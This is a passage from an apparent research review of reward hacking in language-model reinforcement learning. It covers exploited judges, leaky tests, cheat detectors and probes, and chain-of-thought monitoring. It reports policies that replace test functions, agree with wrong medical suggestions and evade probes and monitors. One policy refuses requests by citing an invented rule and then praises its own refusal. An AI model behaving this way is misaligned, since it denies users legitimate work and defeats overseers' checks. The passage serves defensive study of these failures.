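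The policy's ability to produce a feature on request was a poor predictor of whether it would exploit that feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favoured words in 100% of trials, the blessing phrases in 99%, the self-praise in 95% and the layout in 66%. The layout spread more slowly than the other features once the policy had found it. But the policy never exploited the blessing phrases on instruction-following tasks, although it could write them almost every time. The researchers suggest that such phrases are rare in that setting. If so, exploitation depends more on how often the policy produces a feature unprompted.

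### Judges that reason, and a trusted check that failed

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge that reasons before giving its score is safer to train against. They used scores from 0 to 9 instead of pass/fail verdicts. As in the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger model, here gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard. Liu, Yu and colleagues used its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some gave a score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

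With direct scoring, the policy ended up exploiting the training judge in all twelve combinations of four judges and three policies. The training judge's scores climbed, mostly to the maximum, while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the exploitation, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it.

With reasoning judges, the gold scores rose along with the training scores, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one policy, Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it consistently refused the user's request, made up a rule prohibiting the request, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to catch the pattern. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, another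 judge, GPT-4.1, rated the policy's outputs above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set was again a poor predictor of whether policies would visibly exploit a judge. The direct-scoring judge with 14 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.88 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion had 0.86, but only the policies trained with the direct-scoring judge showed visible exploitation. The difference seems to come from training the reasoning judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, because policies also visibly exploited reasoning judges trained without that imitation. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may well make the same mistakes, in which case an output that fools one will also fool the other.

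This matters for the other experiments because their trusted checks (GPT-4o, the rubric panel and the unbiased judge) are all language models. If a policy fooled both the gate and the check, the run would look like real improvement. GPT-4o accepted 15% of the content-free replies that Zhao and colleagues tried. A gap between the gate and such a check is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but the absence of a gap is weaker evidence that the gate is sound. The train puzzles avoid this problem because their trusted check is a program.

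### Leaky code tests that training did not exploit

The best-replicated experiment here is Zhang's, which compared training on leaky Python tests with training on a larger, hardened set and found no increase in false passes. The design was close to ideal for isolating the effect of the tests, because both arms used the same 250 tasks, random seeds and computing budget. There was no KL penalty, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance. Zhang trained three models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, with five seeds per arm and 400 steps per run, for a total of 30 runs.

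The leaky tests rewarded many false passes, which raised the training reward in the Qwen runs by 8.4 percentage points over the hardened tests. But on new tasks, training with the hardened tests led by 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of only 0.75. Zhang had decided beforehand to count anything below 1.5 as a small effect. The average share of false passes among rewarded programs was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. The share fell slightly in the DeepSeek runs, and it did not grow in a continuation to 800 steps either.

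Zhang checked all 2,821 false passes from the Qwen runs and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. The others were mostly due to faults in the extra tests, inputs that the task did not allow, mismatched conventions or time limits. The confirmed share was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for the Llama model. The hardened tests were thus an imperfect trusted check, and the actual leak was only about half the raw count, which is still substantial.

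Zhang interprets the result as selection of existing mistakes rather than learned exploitation. In learned exploitation, the policy changes its behaviour to collect the unearned reward, so false passes should become more common. In selection, the policy keeps making the mistakes it made before training, and some of them pass the weak tests. Besides the lack of growth in false passes, the main evidence comes from the untrained models. Zhang sampled new programs from them and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 most persistent sources of false passes, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common in this filtered sample as after training.

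This is close to the prediction for the idealized optimum, where the bad share on each prompt stays the same. There was still an incentive to do worse, because in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so the whole positive part of the update favoured false passes.

If false passes are mistakes that exist before training, sampling programs at that stage should show where they will occur. The results of the earlier audit, which sampled 16 programs per task, predicted where false passes occurred for all three models, with rank correlations of 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. Controlling for task difficulty hardly changed the Qwen correlation. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, 46% of the Qwen policies' rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2% on the other 173 tasks.

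The audit can miss false passes on hard tasks. On three such tasks, one for each model, it found no false passes, but more than half of the programs rewarded in training were false passes. The untrained models had passed these tasks only one to four times in 16 attempts. Even four correct passes out of four are compatible with a true false-pass share of 60%. Developers using this audit should draw more samples on tasks where few pass.

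The small scale is a serious limit. The policies improved by only two or three points on unseen tasks of the same kind, and a policy that changes so little has little chance to amplify anything, good or bad. The averages also show a hint of damage. On held-out tasks that the audit had flagged as leaky, the Qwen policies trained on hardened tests finished 1.6 points ahead. But Zhang found this after looking at the data, a handful of tasks account for most of it, and it did not clearly recur in the other two models.

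### Which errors a policy could reach and repeat

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by asking whether the policy can trigger false passes often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour. This can be split into two conditions: the policy must sample the error during training (reach it), and one kind of behaviour must earn reward on many prompts (so the policy can repeat it).

| Experiment | What earned unearned reward | When the policy reached it | Same behaviour works on many prompts? | Result |
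|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A bare heading | During a run of 30,000 questions | Yes | Collapse |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned verifier | A symbol or gibberish | Steps 200 to 450 | Yes | True performance fell |
| Helff and colleagues | A list of labels | About step 250 | Yes | Gap grew |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | Partly met criteria | From the start | Yes | Wrong credits grew |
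| Wang and colleagues, six runs | A planted feature | Steps 68 to 478 | Yes | Exploitation |
| Wang and colleagues, two runs | A planted feature | Apparently never | Yes | No exploitation |
| Liu and colleagues, reasoning judge | A refusal citing an invented rule | Probably steps 700 to 1,000 | Yes | Policy fooled both judges |
| Zhang | Particular wrong programs | From the start | No | No growth |

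The last row is an exception to the pattern. The policies produced false passes immediately, but a wrong program that passes one task's tests does not pass another's. If a false pass works on only one of 250 tasks, the policy can earn reward for it only when that task comes up. A bare heading that the judge accepts on every task can earn reward on all 250, and each success makes the policy more likely to produce it on the other 249.

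The pattern leaves several differences between verifiers unexplained. In tests with planted wrong answers, the small verifier that Huang and colleagues used without fine-tuning passed 24% of empty symbols and 21% of gibberish. After fine-tuning, it passed 30% and 11%. These rates are not far apart, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original, but the same starting policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version was also given the question, which Zhao and colleagues found can make a judge easier to fool. That cannot be the whole explanation, because general-verifier was also given the question and passed up to 28% of some kinds of planted answer, yet was not exploited during training.

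Chance may account for some of this. In Li and colleagues' experiment, half of the runs collapsed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the policy could overwrite its own test program and did so in only 2 of 8 runs. Most of the experiments in the table ran each combination of policy and gate once, so a gate that survived might fail with another random seed.

The result for the strong rubric judge is harder to explain. It made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, the policy reached them from the start, and they were just as repeatable. By the two conditions above, wrong credits should have grown, but their share of new credits stayed level for five passes through the training data. Perhaps honest credits remained easier to earn, since this policy was still improving on HealthBench when training stopped. Training until the honest gains run out would test that explanation.

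## Using a detector of cheating as a penalty or filter

The gates discussed so far check whether an output is good. When developers suspect that a policy is cheating a gate, they often add a detector for the cheating. The detector may be a language model that reads the output, or a probe, a small classifier that runs on the policy's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it writes). When the detector flags an output, the developer either subtracts a penalty from its reward or excludes it from the training update.

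A detector starts from a worse position than a correctness check. A wrong answer gets no reward by default, but a cheat has already passed the correctness check and gets the full reward unless the detector catches it. If the detector misses 30% of cheats, those 30% get the same reward as correct solutions. Cheats also tend to work on many prompts, so the policy can repeat the ones the detector misses.

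### Three environments with a known loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (November 2026) tested such detectors over 670 training runs. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments, using ten random seeds per setting. Each environment has a loophole that the researchers can close to get a clean run for comparison. They did not prompt or fine-tune the model to cheat.

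| Environment | What earns reward | What counts as cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Medical advice | 1 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's own suggestion | Agreeing with a wrong suggestion |
| Biographies | Detail, factual correctness and quality, with detail counted twice | Adding many invented facts |

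The coding loophole shows how quickly training can make a rare behaviour common. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier forum report on a version of the same environment, found that the untrained model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of outputs. In every unmonitored run, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps, and the trained models then cheated on 79% of test problems.

For the 2026 coding experiments, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of deception from unrelated datasets. They also used Qwen3 235B as a judge, giving it a general description of cheating that did not describe the loophole. They aimed for a 5% false-block rate on validation data and set the penalty at 3, equal to the reward for passing. A run counted as cheating if cheats came to outnumber correct solutions, or if correctness fell below half its starting level.

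Most runs with either detector still ended in cheating. Final coding performance was slightly above the untrained model's with the judge, slightly below it with the probe, and well below that of the clean runs with both. The policies had learned to cheat in ways the detectors scored as honest. This was partly due to weaknesses the detectors had from the start and, with probes, partly due to changes in the activations.

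### What a cheat earns against an imperfect detector

Wong and colleagues then built simulated detectors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels, giving accuracies of 90% and 70%. A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors. The simulated detectors matched or beat real detectors of similar or higher measured accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving coding performance.

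The 90% detector can be enough because it can make cheating earn less on average than an honest attempt. A cheat always passes the tests, and the detector catches it 90% of the time, so it earns 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. Around the time cheating usually took off, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. The detector wrongly flags 10% of them, so an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average.

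More generally, let R be the reward for passing, λ the penalty and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. An honest attempt earns more than a cheat when

λJ > R(1 − s)

where J is again 1 − false-pass rate − false-block rate. With λ equal to R, honest attempts have to succeed more than 1 − J of the time, which is 20% for this detector. GRPO compares outputs within one prompt, so cheating still pays on prompts that the policy solves less often than that. On a prompt that it cannot solve at all, the penalty has to exceed R/J, or 3.75.

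One run in *Steering RL Training* failed in this way, although its simulated detector was 90% accurate. By about step 100, a fifth of the outputs were cheats. Their average reward was 0.8, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure, so training reinforced them. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have cut the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged honest work more heavily.

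Applying the same calculation to the real detectors, with the error rates measured before training, gives a less favourable picture:

| Detector | Accuracy | Cheats missed | Honest outputs flagged | Cheat earns | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated | 70% | 30% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 86% | 33% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
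| Probe | 76% | 49% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge's 86% accuracy comes mostly from rarely flagging honest work. It misses a third of the cheats, so cheating received about as much reward on average as honest work before the policy learned anything about the judge. With the probe, cheating received much more reward. Part of the gap between the real detectors and the simulated 90%-accurate one therefore comes from how many cheats they catch, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

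The 70% simulated detector is better evidence that random errors are less harmful. Based on these figures, it should have done worse than the judge because it leaves cheating with a larger advantage. It did at least as well, probably because its error rates stayed fixed while the judge's got worse. But matching the real detectors didn't require good performance, since most runs with them ended in cheating.

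A real detector can also work better than a simulated one that makes random errors. In *Steering RL Training*, a probe trained on examples of the cheating itself was only 80% accurate during training, but no run that used it as a penalty ended in cheating. With the simulated 90% accurate detector, one run in three did. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of cheating, in which case some of its apparent mistakes were useful.

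### Penalizing or dropping a flagged output

Dropping an output removes it from the group before the algorithm calculates advantages, so training neither raises nor lowers its probability. Suppose a group of 16 contains 10 cheats, 1 correct solution and 5 honest failures, and the detector catches 9 of the cheats.

- With a penalty of 3, each caught cheat earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure. The missed cheat gets an advantage of +2.65 and each caught one gets −0.38. The advantages of the ten cheats add up to −0.76, so cheating as a whole becomes less likely.
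- If the developer drops the caught cheats, seven outputs remain. The missed cheat gets an advantage of +1.58, and no cheat gets a negative one.

Dropping flagged outputs therefore slows the spread of cheating but doesn't reverse it. *Steering RL Training* found this difference in practice, though with only three seeds per setting. Across all the detectors, four of the runs that dropped flagged outputs ended with cheating rates above 20%, compared with one of the runs that penalized them. In one of the four, the detector eventually flagged more than half of the outputs, so the few cheats it missed dominated each update. However, at equal detector accuracy, dropping left coding performance 2.3 percentage points higher than penalizing did.

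Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels as a perfect detector and dropped every output marked as a cheat, 4 of 10 runs still ended in cheating. The labels marked an output as a cheat only if it replaced the test function and did not solve the problem correctly, so a policy could replace the function, solve the problem, and keep its reward. Training on those outputs reinforced the habit of replacing the function, which carried over to problems that the policy could not solve.

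A detector should therefore flag attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, measured how much this matters when training a detector. They collected 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B and labelled both attempted and successful cheats. For tasks where the model could edit the tests, they calculated how often a detector scored a random attempt to cheat above a random honest output on the same problem. Detectors trained on attempts did so 95% to nearly 100% of the time. Those trained only on successful cheats did so 13% to 65% of the time, and most were worse than guessing.

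The argument for dropping flagged outputs instead of penalizing them is that it puts less pressure on the detector. In the coding environment, probe penalties led policies to change the activations that the probe reads, while dropping flagged outputs did not. Some of the runs with dropping still ended in cheating, through errors that the probe already had. With the judge, dropping had no advantage over penalties.

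### How heavily to intervene

With a light penalty, cheating still increases the reward, but a heavy penalty can make passing the detector's check the main way to earn reward. Wong and colleagues measured this balance as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher ratio ended in cheating less often (correlation −0.65), but when the detector was a probe, their policies also changed the activations somewhat more. Penalties did not reduce cheating when their weight was low or the detector caught few cheats.

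At the other extreme, the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so that nearly every output lost some reward. In 40% of these runs, the policy stopped attempting the problems and settled on useless outputs that the probe scored as harmless.

A heavy penalty worked much better for Jiang and colleagues, who used their detector to train Qwen3-8B on coding tasks. A program that passed the visible tests earned a reward of 1 minus λ times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing programs were cheats. With λ at 2 or 10, that share fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. With λ at 1, 30% of passes were still cheats after 120 steps, and with λ at 0.5, 81% were. When λ is 0.5, a passing cheat still earns 0.5 even if the detector gives it a score of 1, while an honest failure earns nothing.

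The detector's quality probably explains why a penalty of ten times the reward did not ruin learning here. Jiang and colleagues had trained it on a large set of the same model's attempts at similar tasks, so it seldom penalized honest work. The prompts also told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, which made cheating common from the start and gave the detector plenty of examples. A developer facing an unknown loophole has neither a detector trained this way nor a model that cheats so often from the start.

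Ordinary false passes, where a wrong program passes the visible tests without cheating, also remained after the cheats were removed. Only 16% to 17% of attempts passed both the visible tests and a hidden set without cheating, so over a third of the remaining passes were wrong programs.

### Better detectors and easier problems

One way to improve a detector is to let a few runs cheat and train it on their outputs. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe this way, using three unmonitored coding runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, none ended in cheating and the activations did not change. The probe also suppressed cheating in runs with seven new seeds, but in those runs the policies changed the activations as much as they had with the original probe. Full protection therefore seems to require a separate probe for each run, which would mean training every model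 twice. The researchers consider this impractical for most large runs.

Stronger judges also helped, but their advantage appeared only after training. Before training, Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 each caught 67% of cheats and flagged about 4% of honest outputs. Policies trained against Qwen solved 12.7% of test problems, while those trained against GLM solved 19.4% and cheated less often. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) also found that a more capable model was better at telling cheating from honest failure, though it tested models on saved outputs, not during training. Letting the judge reason before answering improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

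Another option is to train on easier problems. On the standard coding set, where the untrained model succeeded 20% of the time, all the unmonitored runs ended in cheating. On an easier set, where it succeeded 49% of the time, 60% of the runs did, and cheating rose sharply about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set hardly changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay the cheating. One possible reason, based on the payoff formula, is that a higher s raises the reward for honest work. With the Qwen judge as a penalty, an honest attempt at the easier problems would earn about 1.87 on average, compared with 1.48 for a cheat.

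### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the detectors' thresholds so as to catch more cheats, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or switched from penalizing to dropping when the detector was a probe. The table compares the results with unmonitored training:

| Environment and detector | Cheating with the original design | Change in cheating with the improved design |
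|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both improved designs reduced cheating to the level of the clean runs, and each change contributed to the reduction. The judge had no effect on medical accuracy, while the probe lowered it by 1.2 points.

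The medical probe was a poor classifier even after the changes. At its original threshold, it caught 18% of cheats and flagged 10% of honest outputs. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% of cheats and flagged 48% of honest outputs. A penalty based on the lower threshold would punish almost half of all honest outputs. Filtering out those outputs only gives the policy less to learn from, which may be why accuracy fell so little.

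For biographies, the stronger judge and the lower threshold were both necessary. The probe remained weak whatever the researchers changed, and its results got slightly worse when they switched to easier subjects and to dropping flagged outputs. It caught 68% of invented biographies in the validation data but only about 30% of those that appeared as cheating became established during training. A low threshold cannot make up for a detector that fails to detect the behaviour the policy learns.

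### Whether to train against detectors at all

Many AI safety researchers object to using detectors in training, particularly those that read a model's internals. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda describes a common belief that this is "the most forbidden technique". These researchers worry that training rewards anything that lowers the detector's score. A low score may then mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that the detector no longer catches it, and the developer can no longer use the detector to tell which.

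One of the coding runs that Wong and colleagues describe supports this concern. The probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of outputs, all wrongly. The policy never started cheating, and by the end of training the probe flagged almost nothing. The run looked like a success by every visible measure. But when the researchers tested the probe on saved examples of cheating from other runs, it caught 48% of them, down from 89%. If the policy had started cheating later, the probe would have missed about half of it.

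Nanda argues that training on internals could plausibly help a great deal with safety and that refusing to study it would be a mistake, but does not claim that it will prove beneficial. Nanda also expects little immediate risk, because laboratories would have to rebuild highly optimized training systems to use it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz in opposing the straightforward version for language models, but supports research into other designs because the human brain seems to base some of its own rewards on internal beliefs.

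The experiments partly support both sides. The results from Jiang and colleagues and the improved medical detectors show that a penalty or filter can remove most visible cheating without making the policy much worse at its task. Jiang and colleagues also found that their detector stayed accurate on the policy's own outputs as training went on, which is what the critics doubt. However, their runs lasted at most 360 steps, and they did not test attacks aimed at the detector. Not every detector stayed as accurate, since the coding probe's catch rate fell to 48%.

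A developer could keep a separate detector out of training as an independent check, but it needs to rely on different evidence from the checker used in training. In three runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%, although the policy had never trained against them. When Jiang and colleagues used a word-frequency detector as the penalty, the policy learned to evade it, and cheats returned to 46% of passing outputs. But their activation-based detector, which they had kept out of that run, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

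### What laboratories report

Laboratories have used detectors both to change the reward and to observe training. Reflection's Beam run, described in the first section, gave zero reward to any submission that a judge classified as a hack. Researchers at OpenAI also penalized a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They reported in 2025 that the penalty could teach the model to hide its intentions instead of stopping the cheating.

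OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought a core research goal. OpenAI monitors the full records of Astra's internal work with tools, including the chain of thought, and can alert staff who are able to stop the work. The card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, and can sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. The company says it changed its grading during reinforcement learning to improve alignment, so it relies on better rewards as well as monitoring.

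Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes evaluations of reward hacking. According to *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's system cards, the company uses its best current model to monitor the training of the next generation. *Steering RL Training* cites an Anthropic experiment on a large model in which penalties based on true labels kept cheating from developing into broader misbehaviour. Developers rarely have such labels outside an experiment.

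Anthropic has also tested inoculation prompting, which does not depend on catching every cheat. The company told a model during training that cheating was allowed, so that the model would not come to associate cheating with misbehaving in general, as described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. This reduced the broader misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiments, but it is less reliable at preventing the cheating itself. *Steering RL Training* tested the method on Qwen3-4B and found that, with the permission removed after training, some models rarely cheated and others cheated almost constantly. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced coding performance the most.

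## Testing a gate before training starts

In most of the experiments so far, the gate's faults came to light only through training. A developer can find many such faults beforehand, in five steps that run from cheap to expensive:

1. Write down what counts as a bad output.
2. Sample outputs from the starting policy.
3. Compare the gate's verdicts on them with a trusted check.
4. Search for false passes that the sample missed.
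5. Run a short pilot that logs the gate's score and the trusted score side by side.

The definition has to cover ambiguous cases before anyone sees results, such as a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps, or one that solves the task but also tampers with the tests. In some of the coding runs by Wong and colleagues, cheating spread even with a perfect detector because the definition left out solutions that did both.

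### Comparing the gate with a trusted check

A quick first test is to change a correct output in ways that should or should not affect the verdict, and check whether the verdict is still right. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing AI assistants in simulated phone apps, did this with the verifier that compares an assistant's actions with a reference solution. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark built on the platform, warns that such tests catch only the failures the developer anticipated, and that the altered outputs may not resemble real ones.

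The developers therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier matched 98% of the labels, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. A simpler gate, in which a language model judged the whole attempt at once, matched 72%, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.83. These figures imply that the simpler gate passed about a third of the failed attempts, while the verifier passed at most 1%.

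The sample used to test a training gate should come from the starting policy, as in Zhang's audit of leaky tests. Labelling only the outputs that pass is enough to estimate q, the share of passing outputs that are bad. Estimating the false-pass rate r also requires labelling some rejected outputs, because r is the share of all bad outputs that pass.

Mahmoud and colleagues chose their two rubric judges this way, using an untrained model's responses to 2,000 prompts. The weak judge agreed with the reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the strong judge agreed on 92%. Wrong credits later grew only under the weak judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result, in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

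Smaller differences in agreement mean little, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found with their judges. A poor result at this step is a good reason to reject a gate, but a gate that does well still has to go through the next step.

### Fuzzing a checker

Fuzzing is an old software-testing technique that feeds a program many awkward inputs and records where it fails. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to checkers for mathematical answers, code, and tool calls. A tool call is structured text in which a model names a tool and its arguments.

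The method starts from tasks with known answers. A generator produces outputs with specific faults, such as two contradictory answers, the wrong tool, or a program that handles only the visible test cases. Each kind of change has a known effect on correctness, so every output can be labeled correct or incorrect. In the mathematics set, some changes leave the answer correct, such as writing a fraction in an equivalent form, and these test whether the checker wrongly blocks correct answers. The developer then runs a loose and a strict version of the checker on every output and inspects those that only the loose version accepts.

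| Checker | Wrong outputs per run | False-pass rate, loose version | False-pass rate, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 56% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs in the loose versions, so their high false-pass rates do not estimate those of real checkers. The effect of each repair is more useful. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-pass rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers changed nothing, and a tighter numerical tolerance then removed the remaining false passes. For tool calls, checking the values of the arguments helped most.

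Ray also tested three open-source checkers. One of them, math-verify, passed 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. Whether those are false passes depends on the definition from the first step. A stricter checker based on the algebra library SymPy passed none of the 60, but it parsed only 76% of all the outputs, while math-verify parsed 90%. The third, jsonschema, passed none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore give the share of outputs parsed alongside the false-pass rate.

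Simple optimization was enough to exploit the planted bugs. Ray ran a search that repeatedly altered the highest-scoring outputs from a fixed set of templates. With the loose mathematics checker as the reward, the search ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted 15% of the outputs. With the strict checker as the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and the strict checker accepted 76% of the outputs.

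The strict checkers' false-pass rate of zero applies only to the generated outputs. Ray wrote the generator, the labels and the strict checkers to the same specification, so none of them would reveal a fault that the specification overlooks. The templates also do not imitate a trained policy's outputs. Even if 120 wrong outputs drawn at random from a policy produced no false passes, the policy could still have a false-pass rate of about 2.5%, and training does not draw outputs at random.

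### Asking a model to beat the tests

A language model told to cheat can find errors that a fuzzer's author did not think of. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tried this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task has a test suite and a reference fix from the project. Claude Sonnet 4 received the bug report, the tests the fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.

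The audit found that 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%, accept a wrong patch. Its first version reported 28.6%, and other papers still cite 28.5%. That version counted all 14 tasks where a patch passed, but on three of them the only passing patches were the reference fix itself. Rajan identified these by comparing every passing patch with the reference, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs.

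The figure also depends on the attacker and on the definition of a wrong patch:

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the reference on any input tried | Tasks where it differs on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closest to training, where the policy has no access to the reference fix. The right-hand column is safer to rely on, because a patch can differ from the reference on some obscure input and still be a valid fix.

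These figures are all shares of tasks on which a search succeeds, and they can be much larger than the share of ordinary passes that are wrong. Rajan estimated that second share using 873 agent-written patches that had passed their tests, differed from the reference, and gone into a coding model's training data. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, compared with 5.4% and 2.3% for two other training sets. A sample of ordinary passes can therefore contain few errors even when a search would find wrong answers that pass on many tasks.

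The trusted check needs testing as well. Rajan used a model to write new tests that would block the wrong patches, and a judge model to decide whether they did. Of the new tests that could be run, 62% rejected the reference fix. Of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, 61 could be checked by running the code, and 31 of those were correct. A trusted check should run the code where it can, rather than rely on a model's judgment.

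Searching for exploits finds different faults than fuzzing does. On a set of scientific tasks, an agent told to get past the graders did not do so on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then fuzzed the graders by corrupting the reference answers in known ways, such as rescaling them or replacing values with blanks, and 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results.

### Selection error and leniency

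*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether measurements taken before training can predict its outcome. It uses a task for which a program can compute the true reward. A set of access rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role or whether a message contains personal data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all. The policy being trained is given a case and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

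A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and a case can have several minimal reasons. The true reward is the explanation's F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), minus deductions if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision. P is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. R is the share of a minimal reason's features that the explanation cites, calculated for the minimal reason that gives the highest share.

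The researchers then built flawed verifiers and tested them on explanations written to be faithful, incomplete, padded with irrelevant features, or wrong in other ways. They measured two things:

- **Selection error** is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. A tie counts as half.
- **Leniency** is the verifier's score minus the true reward, on average. A positive value means that the verifier is lenient, and a negative one that it is strict.

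When a good and a bad output are drawn at random, a pass/fail gate's selection error is (1 − J)/2, where J is Youden's index, so it adds no information beyond J. Selection error is useful when testers choose the outputs, because deliberately padded explanations can expose a fault that rarely appears in a random sample.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each verifier for 150 steps. Its true reward at the start was 0.731, and training on the exact reward raised this to 0.871 on average over two runs. The table shows the first run with each flawed verifier:

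| Verifier | Selection error | Tendency | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only: checks just the decision | 0.504 | Lenient | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: checks that the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | Lenient | 0.667 |
| Recall-only: ignores irrelevant extras | 0.132 | Lenient | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | Strict | 0.678 |
| Language model that extracts the cited features | 0.090 | Strict | 0.865 |

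The sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Citing more features can only help settle the decision, so the policy learned to cite extra ones. The average number it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and in a second run from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations did not get longer, so a monitor that measured only length would not have detected the change.

The outcome-only verifier also wasted 137 of the 150 training steps. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so those steps produced no update.

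The language-model verifier gave higher scores than the exact reward at the start of training, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. But the audit found that the verifier was slightly strict and seldom wrong about which explanation was better. The policy trained against it did about as well as those trained on the exact reward.

Across all the runs, the loss of true reward compared with exact training roughly followed

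loss ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which rewards within a group differed. The fitted β was 1.81 for lenient verifiers and 0.77 for strict ones. A lenient verifier can reward a bad behaviour that the policy is able to learn, whereas a strict one mostly wastes good work. For the sufficiency verifier, the formula gives a loss of 0.207 and the actual loss was 0.204. However, the researchers fitted the formula after these runs had finished, and it predicts only about half of the loss for the outcome-only verifier.

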